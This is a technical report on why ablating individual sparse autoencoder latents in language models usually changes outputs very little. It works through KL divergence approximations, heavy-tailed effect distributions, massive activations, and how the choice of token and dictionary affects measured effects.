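# Sparse autoencoder latents whose ablation barely changes model outputs

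## What is removed when one latent is ablated?

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a language model. It rewrites each vector of numbers inside the model as a sum of a few vectors from a fixed set of thousands or even millions. Each member of this set is called a latent, and many latents seem to track something a person can name, such as text in Arabic script or words that begin with S. To test whether the model relies on a latent, researchers ablate it. They remove its contribution from the vector, run the rest of the model and compare the predictions. When they ablate latents one at a time, a few ablations change the predictions a lot, but most barely change them. Explaining this pattern requires knowing what an ablation removes and how much change to expect from it.

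### Logits, loss and KL divergence

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every token it computes a probability for each possible next token. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each token has a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its output to. After the last layer, a matrix turns this vector into logits, one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Adding 3 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

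Cross-entropy loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). KL divergence compares the model's whole next-token distribution before the ablation, p, with the one after it, q, by summing p ln(p/q) over the vocabulary. It doesn't depend on which token actually came next, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

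### How the autoencoder splits a vector

Let h be the residual-stream vector at one token. The encoder multiplies h by a matrix and adds a bias, which gives one number per latent. An activation function then sets most of these numbers to zero, and the results are the latents' activations, aᵢ. Each latent also has a fixed vector dᵢ, its decoder direction, usually of length one. The reconstruction of h is the sum of all the aᵢdᵢ plus a bias b. The full set of latents is called the dictionary. The same method works on other vectors inside the model. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied it to the 512 neurons of a one-layer transformer and trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

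Dictionaries differ mainly in how they get most activations to zero. Bricken and colleagues used a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and added an L1 penalty, a constant times the sum of the activations, to the training objective. The penalty drives many activations to zero but also shrinks the ones that stay. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) showed this shrinkage in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. When they kept the same latents active and refitted only their values, the activations in ReLU dictionaries rose on average. Their preferred alternative, TopK, keeps the k largest numbers at each token and needs no penalty.

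Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, instead gave every latent its own threshold. Their JumpReLU function outputs zero below the threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. The penalty depends on the number of active latents, not on how strongly they activate. The average number of active latents per token is called the dictionary's L0. Shrinkage matters for ablation because, when a dictionary understates a latent's activation, ablating that latent subtracts too little, and the rest of its direction stays in the model.

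Training in all these versions minimizes the squared distance between h and its reconstruction, with a penalty for using many latents or, in TopK, a hard limit on their number. Some versions add an auxiliary term to revive latents that have stopped activating. The standard objective does not depend on what the model later does with h. Bricken and colleagues point this out ("we make no use of the downstream effects") and grant that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training text that is irrelevant to how the network works. Because training does not use the model's predictions, they count a sensible change in those predictions after an ablation as independent evidence that the latent is real.

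Conversely, a latent that reproduces a lot of the variation in h lowers the training loss even if no later layer uses its direction. Braun and colleagues proposed in 2024 to train on the KL divergence of the model's output instead, which partly addresses this problem. The standard ReLU, TopK and JumpReLU recipes do not address it.

The reconstruction is never perfect, so an exact account of the vector needs one more term:

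h = a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + … + b + e

Here e is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the dictionary doesn't capture. Marks, Rager and colleagues (*Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024) trained dictionaries for Pythia-70M, a small open model, and found that e accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

### Subtracting from the activation or from the reconstruction

The more careful procedure keeps e. Researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, encode h to get the activation a of the latent being tested, and replace h with h − a·d, where d is that latent's decoder direction. They then run the remaining layers as usual. Noël (2026), in *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, makes this edit and measures the KL divergence at the ablated token and at the tokens one and three positions later. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, make the same edit by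 inserting the autoencoder into the model, adding e back to its output, and setting one activation to zero. They record the change in a chosen metric, then restore the activation before testing the next latent.

Ablating one latent subtracts a single vector, a·d, from h. With nothing ablated, the reconstruction plus the error e equals h exactly, so the baseline is the original model and any change in output comes from the subtraction. The encoder does not run again on the edited vector, so the other latents' activations and e stay the same, and anything they carry of the same concept remains.

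The other procedure discards e, so the model runs on the reconstruction alone, and researchers zero one latent inside it. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) scores such an ablation as the KL divergence from the original model to the ablated reconstruction, minus the KL divergence from the original model to the intact reconstruction, averaged over layers. The ablation again subtracts a·d, but now from the reconstruction, which can be a poor starting point. When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from a 16-million-latent dictionary into GPT-4, the loss rose to what they would expect of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

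Both procedures require a value to replace a. Zero-ablation uses zero. Mean-ablation uses a reference value r, normally the latent's average over some set of texts, so the edit becomes (r − a)·d. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) writes out both edits and keeps the error term in each. The choice hardly matters for a rare latent, because an activation of 4 on one token in a thousand gives an average of 0.004. For a latent that is often active, mean-ablation removes only the difference between a and r, and it also adds r·d at tokens where the latent was off. Such latents are scarce. Rajamanoharan and colleagues report that under 0.06% of the latents in a dictionary of 131,000 are active on more than a tenth of tokens.

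Setting one latent to zero is a much milder intervention than replacing a whole residual-stream vector with zeros, because zero is the latent's ordinary value on most tokens. The well-known warning against zero-ablation is mostly about the larger intervention. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) prefers mean-ablation as a baseline because zeroing the whole vector pushes the model far outside its normal range and inflates the apparent damage.

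### From the edit to a change in the logits

For a small edit, each logit changes almost linearly. To first order, ablating a latent with activation a and decoder direction d changes a logit by −a times the logit's slope along d. One backward pass from the logit gives its slopes for all latents. Part of each slope comes from the direct path, where the residual stream carries d to the final matrix without any later layer acting on it. The direct logit weight is the amount by which one unit of activation raises the logit through this path. The rest of the slope comes from the effect of d on the later layers.

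Guo and colleagues compared slope-based estimates of ablation effects with real single-latent ablations in four models, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. The estimate had the right sign for 91–97% of the ablations that had any effect. They also tested the estimate by pushing activations along decoder directions. It had the right sign for nearly all latents when the push was as large as the latent's highest observed activation, but failed for most at five times that size. A zero-ablation never moves a token's vector by more than the latent's own activation, so it stays within the range where the estimate usually had the right sign. However, Marks and colleagues found that a single slope underestimates the true effect in the earliest layers, so they averaged the slope over ten points between the original and replacement values.

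The length of the edit is a poor guide to its effect. In an example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" and gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Zero-ablating the latent that ranked first on a score of statistical association with the answer barely changed that probability. Ablating the latent ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although that edit was a quarter as long. Guo and colleagues picked the example after seeing their results, so it doesn't show how often this happens. Predictions from the backward pass were close to both outcomes.

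### From logits to KL divergence

Take a choice between just two tokens, and let p be the probability of one of them. If an ablation shifts the difference between their logits by δ, then for small δ

KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) δ²

KL is zero at δ = 0 and positive on both sides, so its slope there is zero. Its expansion in δ therefore has no linear term and starts with a quadratic one, whose curvature is p(1 − p).

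Suppose a latent has activation 4 and a direct logit weight of 0.05 on one of the two tokens. Removing it lowers that logit by 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. At p = 0.5, the KL divergence is ½ × 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.005 nats. At p = 0.99, the same shift gives about 0.0002 nats, 25 times less, because the probability was already close to 1. Bricken and colleagues similarly note that logit weights can overstate a latent's importance if it is active only where other latents have already made the tokens it promotes extremely unlikely.

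With a full vocabulary, the formula becomes KL ≈ ½ δhᵀGδh, where δh is the edit and G is a matrix, computed from the unedited run, that measures how strongly each direction in h affects the output probabilities. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this on small edits in 11 models and found a median ratio of measured to predicted KL of 1.000, with a range of 0.948 to 1.224. He also ran 303 single-latent ablations in Pythia-410M, using a TopK dictionary at layer 12. The formula's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.997 with the measured KL, compared with 0.896 for the activation alone. Rank correlation measures only order, so the predicted magnitudes could still be off. The leading correction to the formula grows with the cube of the edit's size, and part of it comes from the curvature of the later layers.

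One consequence of the quadratic form matters more than any other here. Suppose that a concept shifts the logit difference by δ in total, and that a single latent supplies a share s of the shift, perhaps because a larger dictionary has split one latent into several narrower ones. Ablating that latent shifts the difference by sδ, and the KL divergence is

½ p(1 − p) (sδ)² = s² × (the KL of removing the whole concept)

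With a full vocabulary, too, the effect of ablating a latent scales with s², where s is the share of the concept's vector in h that the latent supplies. Ablating a latent that supplies half of the vector has a quarter of the effect of removing all of it, and ablating one that supplies a tenth has a hundredth. If ten latents contribute equally to a total shift of 1 at p = 0.5, ablating each one separately gives 0.00125 nats, which adds up to 0.0125 nats. Ablating all ten in the same forward pass gives 0.125 nats, ten times the sum of the separate effects.

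The rule that KL grows with the square of the shift holds only when shifts are small and the latents shift the output in the same direction. For a total shift of 4, KL grows more slowly than that, so ablating a latent that carries a quarter of the concept produces about 9% of the full effect instead of 6.25%. If two latents shift the output in opposite directions, ablating either one alone can change the output more than ablating both.

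The same arithmetic shows why the two ablation procedures can disagree about a latent. Suppose that dropping e has already shifted the logit difference by 0.5, again at p = 0.5. If removing the latent shifts it another 0.2 in the same direction, KL rises by 0.03 nats, six times the 0.005 that the error-keeping procedure gives. If removing the latent shifts it back by 0.2, KL falls by 0.02, and the latent gets a negative score because its removal brings the output closer to the original.

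### Why the loss can fall

The KL divergence from the original model to the ablated one is zero if the predictions are unchanged and positive otherwise, whether they got better or worse. A change in loss can have either sign. In the worked example, removing the latent raises the loss by about 0.105 nats if the token it supported comes next, and lowers the loss by about 0.095 if the other token does. KL is the average of these two changes, weighted by the model's original probabilities, so it is only 0.005. A fall in loss means that the latent had been supporting the wrong token. When Bricken and colleagues ablated their Arabic-script latent, predictions of Arabic characters got worse and the prediction of a full stop got better. Over a long text such gains and losses can cancel, so the average change in loss can be near zero even when many predictions have changed.

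### Latents that were never active

Ablating many latents has no effect because they are dead. A dead latent never activates, so a = 0 everywhere and there is nothing to subtract. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. Without preventive measures, up to 90% of their latents died in training. With those measures, 7% of the latents in their 16-million-latent dictionary were dead, which is still more than a million.

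Other latents are alive but don't activate on the text researchers use. One of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries that Chanin and colleagues studied has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so more than 99% of its latents are off at an average token. Zero-ablating any of those latents at that token changes nothing. This can happen even with latents selected in advance. Picozzi selected 71 latents using one set of passages, and 14 of them never activated on the held-out test passages.

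Comparing two prompts filters out more latents. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) scores latents by how much their activations differ between a clean and a corrupted input, so a latent with the same activation on both gets zero even if the model depends on it heavily. Out of 425,984 latents, between about 10,700 and 31,100 received a score on any one example.

A count of inert latents that includes those inactive on the test text mostly measures sparsity. The puzzle concerns latents that do activate on the test text but whose ablation has a near-null effect, meaning one too small to tell from zero or from the effect of a matched control, such as subtracting a random vector of the same length at the same token. Ablating them changes h by a vector of length a, but the next-token distribution hardly changes.

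## How unequal are the effects across a dictionary?

Even among latents that activate, ablation effects differ by factors of hundreds. Noël measured the spread in nine dictionaries from Gemma Scope, a public collection of sparse autoencoders that Google trained on its Gemma 2 models. The nine cover two model depths, three dictionary sizes and L0 values from 22 to 445. Noël took 300 latents from each, ablated them one at a time while keeping the reconstruction error, and recorded the KL divergence at tokens where each latent is most active.

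Across the nine dictionaries, the strongest latent had between 33 and 464 times the effect of the median latent. The top 5% of latents (15 out of 300) accounted for between 36% and 73% of the summed effect. If all latents had equal effects, those 15 would account for 5%.

The same ratios limit how many latents can be completely inert. If more than half of a sample did nothing, the median effect would be zero or close to rounding error, and the ratio of maximum to median would be enormous. So the typical Gemma Scope latent changes the output at the tokens where it is most active, but the change is small and rarely alters the most likely next token. In a related test on 1,500 latents, ablation changed that token in only 1.7% to 11% of cases.

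### A handful of latents make the tail

Noël also compared the variance of the effects in a sample of 240 latents with the variance in a control dictionary that had not been trained normally. The ratio was 42.1, but excluding the strongest latent reduced it to 7.2 and left the ratio of the medians unchanged. That one latent therefore accounted for about 83% of the variance in the sample. Because variance depends on squared distances from the mean, its effect must be roughly 34 standard deviations above the average of the others.

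This makes the usual error bars hard to trust. A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing many new samples of 240 latents from the original 240, with replacement. About 37% of these samples omit the strongest latent, and the variance ratio changes sharply depending on whether it is included. Noël instead recommends a jackknife curve, which shows how the statistic changes as the strongest latents are removed.

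The instability also affects how many latents count as inert. One natural threshold is the control's 99th percentile, the effect that only 1% of control latents exceed. With about 200 latents, that percentile depends on the top two or three, and its bootstrap interval spans a factor of 11.3. As a result, the share of trained latents above the threshold has an interval of 4.2% to 39.6%, which leaves roughly 60% to 96% below it. Across that range, most trained latents are weaker than a strong control latent, but the size of that majority is very uncertain.

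Comparisons near the middle of the distribution are much steadier. In an estimate that also used 240 latents, a typical latent from a Gemma Scope dictionary had 2.27 times as much effect per unit of edit length as a typical latent from an untrained dictionary, with an interval of 1.93 to 2.66.

### Can ordinary variation produce such a tail?

These figures could come from two kinds of latents, a few that the model uses and many that it doesn't, or from a single continuous distribution of effects. The calculations in this subsection are this report's illustration, not Noël's.

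Suppose the logarithms of the effects follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The effects themselves are then lognormal, and about two-thirds of them lie within a factor of e^σ of the median. The top 5% hold this share of the total:

share = Φ(σ − 1.645)

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x, and 1.645 is the value it exceeds 5% of the time. To compute the share, we weight each latent by its effect. For a lognormal distribution, this weighting shifts the bell curve of the logarithms up by σ standard deviations without changing its width. The cutoff for the top 5% was 1.645 standard deviations above the old center, so it is 1.645 − σ standard deviations above the new one. When σ = 0, all latents have equal effects, and the formula correctly gives 5%.

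A share of 36% implies σ ≈ 1.29, and a share of 73% implies σ ≈ 2.26. Two-thirds of the latents lie within a factor of 3.6 of the median in the first case and within a factor of about 10 in the second. The weaker half of the latents accounts for 10% of the total effect in the first case and 1.2% in the second.

The same two values of σ can be used to predict the ratio of the strongest latent's effect to the median. The largest of 300 draws from a bell curve typically lies about 2.83 standard deviations above the center, so the ratio should be around e^(2.83σ). That is roughly 40 for the smaller σ and 600 for the larger, compared with Noël's range of 33 to 464. An exact match would mean little, because the largest draw varies widely. At σ = 2.26, nine in ten samples of 300 would give a ratio between about 190 and 3,200.

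The maximum-to-median ratio also depends on how many latents a study tests. In a full dictionary of 16,384 latents, the same two distributions would give ratios of about 160 and 7,000, so ratios from samples of different sizes aren't directly comparable. The share of the total effect that comes from the top 5% of latents depends much less on sample size.

Lognormal distributions arise when a quantity is the product of several independent factors, since the logarithms of the factors add up. The small-edit formula for KL divergence has exactly this form once the logit shift δ is written as the activation a times a slope w, the shift per unit of activation:

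KL ≈ ½ p(1 − p) × a² × w²

Squaring doubles the spread of the logarithms of a and w. If s_a, s_w and s_p are the standard deviations of the logarithms of a, w and p(1 − p), and the three vary independently, then

σ² = 4s_a² + 4s_w² + s_p²

If s_a = s_w = 0.5 and s_p = 0.7, then σ ≈ 1.58 and the top 5% of latents hold 47% of the total. A spread of 0.5 puts two-thirds of latents within a factor of 1.65 of the median. Raising s_a and s_w to 0.75, which widens that factor to 2.1, increases the top 5%'s share to 72%. So fairly modest variation in activation size, downstream sensitivity and prediction confidence is enough to cover most of Noël's range.

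There is direct evidence that at least the length of the edit varies this much. Noël sorted latents by how often they activate and found that the median length rose from 3.60 in the rarest tenth to 14.76 in the most frequent tenth. At equal sensitivity, this fourfold difference makes a 17-fold difference in KL. Length and sensitivity may not be independent, though. The tail gets heavier if latents with large activations lie along more sensitive directions, and lighter if they lie along less sensitive ones.

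A separate class of inert latents is still possible. Suppose 30% of a dictionary has no effect and the effects of the rest are lognormal with σ ≈ 1.11. The top 5% of all latents again account for 36% of the total effect, and the strongest of 300 again has about 38 times the median effect. Noël's two summary figures therefore fit both this mixture and the single distribution. A histogram of the log effects of a few thousand latents could distinguish them, since an inert group would appear as a second peak at the low end or a cluster at the measurement's noise floor.

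### Effect per firing and effect on average loss

Noël's figures cover the effects at tokens where the latent is active. Other studies average the change in loss over all tokens, including the great majority where the latent is off. The two measures can differ by several orders of magnitude.

If ablating a latent raises loss by 0.005 nats each time it activates, and it activates on one token in 10,000, its effect on average loss is 0.005 / 10,000 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ nats per token. Ablating a second latent might raise loss by only 0.0005 nats per firing, but if that latent is active on a tenth of tokens, its average effect is 5 × 10⁻⁵ nats per token. The first latent's average effect is a hundred times smaller, although its effect per firing is ten times larger. A test on 33,000 tokens would contain only about three firings of the first latent, too few to learn much about it.

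In six released Gemma Scope dictionaries, Noël found that latents were active at a median of 103 positions in roughly 197,000 tokens, or about one token in 1,900. If ablating a latent with this firing rate has an effect of 0.005 nats each time it fires, its average effect over all tokens is 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ nats. We should therefore expect a near-zero effect on average loss even from a latent that the model relies on whenever it is active.

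A latent's effect on average loss is its effect per firing multiplied by its firing rate, so effects on average loss should be more unequal than effects per firing. In the lognormal illustration, if effects per firing have σ = 1.29 and the logarithms of the firing rates vary independently with a standard deviation of 1.5, the combined σ is about 1.98. The top 5% of latents then account for 63% of the total effect, up from 36%.

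Much of this inequality is already present in the activations, before later layers act on them. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* reports that, in TopK dictionaries with an L0 of about 128, the top 10% of latents held about 86% of the activation mass. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all latents have equal shares and close to 1 when one latent has everything, was 0.903. A lognormal distribution with σ = 2.36, which gives the top 10% the same 86% share, predicts a Gini coefficient of 0.905, so the lognormal assumption fits well here. An alternative training method in the same paper lowered the coefficient to 0.670, so this much concentration isn't inevitable.

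*Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes a power law across the dictionary, in which a small subset of latents captures most of the information. When only the first k latents were used for reconstruction, ordering them by mean squared activation gave the lowest error at every k, better than ordering them by how often they activate. If decoder directions have length one, a latent's mean squared activation equals the average squared length of the edit made by ablating it. In the small-edit formula, it is therefore the part of the latent's average effect that comes from the latent itself, and the rest comes from how sensitive the model is to edits along the latent's direction.

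However, multiplying an average edit by an average sensitivity can misestimate an ablation's effect. Guo and colleagues write the first-order effect as that product plus a covariance term, which is nonzero when the edit is large on the same prompts where the output is most sensitive to it. They point to rarely active latents as the typical case. For example, a latent for Arabic script might be active only where its direction matters, so an average sensitivity over ordinary English text would understate its effect.

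Increases and decreases in loss can also cancel out in an average, and changes in both directions are common. In 46% of Noël's measurements, ablating the latent raised the probability of the token the model had originally ranked most likely.

### Which latents are at the top

The strongest latent Noël found raises the logit of the letter k and had 12 times the effect of the runner-up. Its decoder direction affects the output almost directly, with little contribution from later layers. Noël also scored each latent by how unevenly its direction shifts the logits through this direct path. The score's rank correlation with ablation effect was 0.375 in a Gemma Scope dictionary, 0.264 in a dictionary Noël trained, and close to zero in the controls.

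Only about 20 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 are as trivial as the k latent. Noël argues that a realistic sample does not include any of them, and that the well-aligned latents it does include mostly respond to whole words. The first claim is a little too strong, because a random sample of 300 has about a 31% chance of including at least one of the 20, and one is enough to set the maximum and dominate the variance. Some of the difference between a ratio of 33 and a ratio of 464 may be due to chance in sampling.

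To avoid depending on which latents happen to be sampled, Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, ablated every live latent, one at a time, in dictionaries for nine language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK dictionaries with 64 active latents per token at each model's middle layer, which gave between 2,016 and 9,795 live latents per model. A latent counted as live if it was active on more than about one training token in a thousand, so the sweeps leave out the very rare latents. Delisle and Tan subtracted each latent's contribution from the reconstruction, without the error term, and recorded the rise in average loss over about 33,000 predictions.

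The mean effect of the 50 strongest latents ranged from 0.016 nats per prediction in Gemma-2-2B to 0.110 in Qwen-2.5-7B. In GPT-2, ablating a single latent raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by 17%, which corresponds to 0.157 nats. The top-50 effects sum to 4.83 nats in GPT-2 and 5.50 in Qwen. These sums exceed the models' entire losses before ablation, about 3.9 and 2.6 nats, so the effects can't be shares of the model's performance.

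Many of these strong latents were specific to one training run. In GPT-2, 47 of the top 50 had no close match in a second dictionary that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random. Delisle and Tan traced this to massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates at a few tokens, often the first token of a text. These activations make the residual stream vary mainly along one direction, which accounts for 70% to 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers of these models.

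A dictionary can reproduce such a direction v with one latent that points along it or with several that point mostly elsewhere. Suppose two equally active latents lie at an angle θ to v, on opposite sides of it. Their components along v add up to the right vector, and their sideways components cancel. Ablating one latent removes half of the component along v and leaves the other latent's sideways component uncancelled. If v has length 1 and θ is 80 degrees, each latent contributes a vector of length 2.9, so ablating one produces an error of that length, while ablating both produces an error of length 1.

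Delisle and Tan checked this by removing only the sideways part of each top-50 latent's contribution, leaving v intact. This reproduced 88% to 100% of the mean effect in GPT-2, two Pythia models and Qwen. In Qwen, the effects of removing the sideways parts one at a time summed to 5.07 nats, but removing all 50 in the same pass had an effect of only 1.98 nats, as one would expect if the parts largely cancel each other.

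Latents of this kind make up about 1% of the live ones but account for 2 to 66 times their proportional share of the total ablation effect. In GPT-2, the first token of the text accounts for much of this. Later tokens attend heavily to it, so an edit there can affect predictions throughout the text. When Delisle and Tan ranked the latents only by their effects after the first token, the share of the top 50 with a match in another dictionary rose from 5.5% to 70%.

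Excluding every latent noticeably aligned with v lowers the mean top-50 effect from 0.097 to 0.013 nats in GPT-2, but only from 0.018 to 0.015 in Gemma-2-9B. Massive activations therefore inflate the largest effects in some models but cannot fully explain why effects are unequal. Noël's tail appears in Gemma 2, where massive activations matter least, and in released dictionaries trained without the start-of-text token.

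### Counting what an ablation affects

A different question is how widely each ablation spreads its effect, whatever its size. Gao and colleagues studied this in 2024 with TopK dictionaries at layer 8 of GPT-2 small. At a given token they ablated the active latents one at a time and recorded the change in every logit at that token and the ones after it, 16 positions in all. At each position they subtracted the median change, to remove any shift common to all logits. They then computed

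(sum of absolute changes)² / (sum of squared changes)

This measure equals n when n logits change by equal amounts and the rest don't change, so it acts as an effective number of affected logits. Dividing it by the total number of logits gives a fraction. The ablations scored 10% to 14%, while ablating single coordinates of the residual stream scored 60%. Random changes drawn from a normal distribution would score 2/π (about 64%).

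The effects that Gao and colleagues call sparse are sparse relative to those of single coordinates, but 10% to 14% of GPT-2's 50,257-token vocabulary is still about 5,000 to 7,000 logits at each position. The fraction also doesn't measure the size of the changes, and would be the same if every change were a thousand times smaller. A latent with a near-null effect can therefore score as very sparse, and one that changes the whole distribution can score as dense. Gao and colleagues measured how the effect of one latent is spread over the vocabulary, while Noël measured how the total effect is spread over latents, and neither result can be inferred from the other.

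How unequal a dictionary looks also depends on what is counted. In *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, Kendiukhov (2026) ablated each of the 4,065 sufficiently active latents at one layer of Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. For each ablation, Kendiukhov counted the latents in three later layers whose activations shifted consistently and by more than half a standard deviation, across 20 cells. The median ablation affected 284 later latents, the largest affected 2,138, and only 8 ablations affected none.

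The maximum is thus 7.5 times the median, far less than in Noël's dictionaries. Kendiukhov describes the distribution as heavy-tailed, but the 72 latents with more than 1,000 connections, 1.8% of those tested, account for only about 6% to 7% of all connections. The comparison is loose because Geneformer is not a language model, and the layer and dictionary also differ. Still, part of the gap comes from how connections are counted. A later latent that shifts by ten standard deviations counts the same as one that shifts by 0.6, and scaling each shift by its normal variation reveals small but consistent changes that may never reach the output.

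The sweep also shows the risk of testing only latents that are already labeled. In an earlier study, Kendiukhov traced the 30 latents from this layer with the clearest biological annotations. They averaged 1,737 connections, compared with 343 in the full sweep, although the earlier count covered twelve later layers instead of three and used more cells. Of the 20 most connected latents in the full sweep, 8 had no annotation, so the earlier selection rule would have missed them.

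## How much does the way of measuring decide which latents look inert?

A latent that is active on one token in 1,900 is active more than 500 times in a million tokens, and ablating it can have a different effect each time. Researchers who reduce those effects to one number must choose which tokens to edit, where to read the output, what to measure and whether to divide by the size of the edit. Any of these choices can make a latent that affects the output look inert.

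### The dictionary determines the test token

Researchers usually measure the effect of ablating a latent at the token where its activation is highest. Noël points out that this token depends on the dictionary being tested. A second dictionary for the same model can contain a nearly identical latent whose activation peaks on a different word. Researchers then ablate the two latents in different sentences, so any difference in effect looks like a difference between the latents.

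Noël compared six Gemma Scope dictionaries for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, matching latents across dictionaries by the cosine between their decoder directions. Matched latents peaked at the same token in 30% to 48% of cases, depending on the pair of dictionaries. Closer matches agreed more often, but even above a cosine of 0.9, where the two directions are almost the same, agreement was 60.2% in one comparison and 52.3% in another.

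Averaging over every active token avoids the problem. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, do this for latents that respond to a single word, and leave out latents with fewer than five active tokens. Noël surveyed five papers that ablate single latents and listed this one among those that don't report the position, but the paper's methods section does state the position.

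### How much the token matters

To separate the effect of the token from the effect of the dictionary, Noël trained six TopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and six for Gemma-3-1B. The six for each model started from the same random initialization, so latent 500, for example, began as the same direction in each. In one dictionary, the decoder directions could change freely. In two others, they were kept close to their starting values, one more tightly than the other. The remaining three used a tenth of the learning rate, 41 active latents per token instead of 82, or a different order of training text. Noël then ablated the same latents in every dictionary, at up to six tokens per latent, and divided the variance of the effects among its sources.

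An early version of this analysis used 96 text sequences and 200 latents in Gemma-2-2B, and measured each dictionary at its own strongest tokens. Differences between latents accounted for 16.9% of the variance and overall differences between dictionaries for 3.2%. Another 12.5% came from the latent-by-dictionary component, which is large when a latent has a strong effect in one dictionary and a weak one in another. The remaining 67.4% was variation among the six tokens of a single latent in a single dictionary.

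These shares imply that two measurements of the same latent, at two of its own strongest tokens, have a correlation of only about 0.30:

(16.9 + 12.5) / (16.9 + 12.5 + 67.4) ≈ 0.30

If the measurements are roughly normally distributed, a latent that falls in the weaker half at one token has about a 60% chance of falling in the weaker half at another, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Two averages over six tokens each would have a correlation of 0.72, and averages over about 21 tokens would reach 0.9. A list of inert latents based on one token each would therefore change a lot if the researchers picked different tokens.

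It is not clear why ablating the same latent changes the output more at some tokens than at others. In Noël's regression, the strength of the activation, its rank among the latent's activations and the token's position in the text together explained only 0.5% of the variation within latents. This may be because the regression left out how sensitive the later layers are to the latent's direction and how confident the prediction is. In the small-edit formula, KL depends on both of these as well as on the activation. If a latent's six strongest activations are similar in size, most of the variation has to come from sensitivity and confidence, which depend on the surrounding text.

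Noël acknowledges a flaw in the early analysis. It measured each dictionary at its own tokens, so the latent-by-dictionary component mixed real disagreement about a latent with differences in which tokens were measured. Noël had concluded from this analysis that causal importance is not a property of the latent at all, but later withdrew that claim.

The corrected analysis used 384 sequences and measured each latent twice, first at the tokens where it was most active in each dictionary and then at shared tokens where it was active in all six. Switching to shared tokens reduced the latent-by-dictionary component from 7.6% to 0.0% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B and from 11.9% to 2.4% in Gemma-3-1B. The method sets negative estimates to zero, so 0.0% means the component was too small to detect. Nearly all of the apparent disagreement between dictionaries about these latents came from the choice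 of token.

Noël gives no new figure for variation within latents, but the reliability coefficients in the same analysis allow an estimate. The coefficient is

L / (L + I + P/6)

where L is the variance between latents, I is the latent-by-dictionary component and P is the variance among a latent's six tokens. At the common tokens it was 0.869 for Gemma-2-2B and 0.767 for Gemma-3-1B. If overall differences between the dictionaries are negligible, P comes to about 47% of the variance in the first model and 58% in the second. That is lower than 67.4%, but the token still matters about as much as the latent, or more.

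These latents are also a favorable sample. Only 55% of the tested latents in Gemma-2-2B and 35% in Gemma-3-1B were active at enough common tokens to be compared, and the excluded latents tended to be those whose strongest tokens varied most between dictionaries. When the full samples were measured at each dictionary's own tokens, the latent-by-dictionary component was 18.4% in Gemma-2-2B and 24.8% in Gemma-3-1B. The rule for choosing common tokens also matters, at least in Gemma-3-1B. Noël's main rule favors tokens where all six dictionaries show a strong activation. A second rule, which allowed more contested tokens, again gave 0.0% for Gemma-2-2B but gave 6.3% for Gemma-3-1B.

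The experiment covers one model family, and its dictionaries were trained on 12 million tokens, compared with billions for Gemma Scope. Testing on more text doesn't improve the match between dictionaries. As the test corpus grew from 96 to 1,536 sequences, the share of latents that peaked at the same token in any two of the Gemma-2-2B dictionaries fell from 18.1% to 10.0%, because a larger corpus has more tokens where a latent can peak.

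The shared initialization is a bigger restriction, since dictionaries in practice rarely have one. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested dictionaries with different random seeds in the image encoders DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li ablated a latent on every token of 500 images, ablated its closest match in another dictionary on the same images, and compared the two changes in the encoder's whole output. A pair passed if the difference between the changes was at most half the size of the first change. Between 12% and 70% of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pair passed when the second dictionary had random decoder directions.

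The choice of token can't explain the failures here, because Li edited and read all of them. The latents themselves differ, and similar decoder directions don't guarantee similar effects. At the edited layer, the squared difference between two latents' contributions, relative to the first latent's, is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the decoder directions, ρ is the cosine between the two latents' activations across all tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation sizes. With r = 1, c = 0.95 and ρ = 0.7, the result is 0.67, far above the 0.25 that corresponds to Li's limit. Measuring at common tokens removes one source of disagreement between dictionaries, but in dictionaries with different seeds a good deal will probably remain.

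### Latents that are silent at the last token

Many studies look only at the last token of a prompt, where the model produces its answer. In the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak", a latent for the country might be active at "Turkey" and inactive at "speak". It can still affect the answer, because attention in later layers copies information from earlier tokens to the last one.

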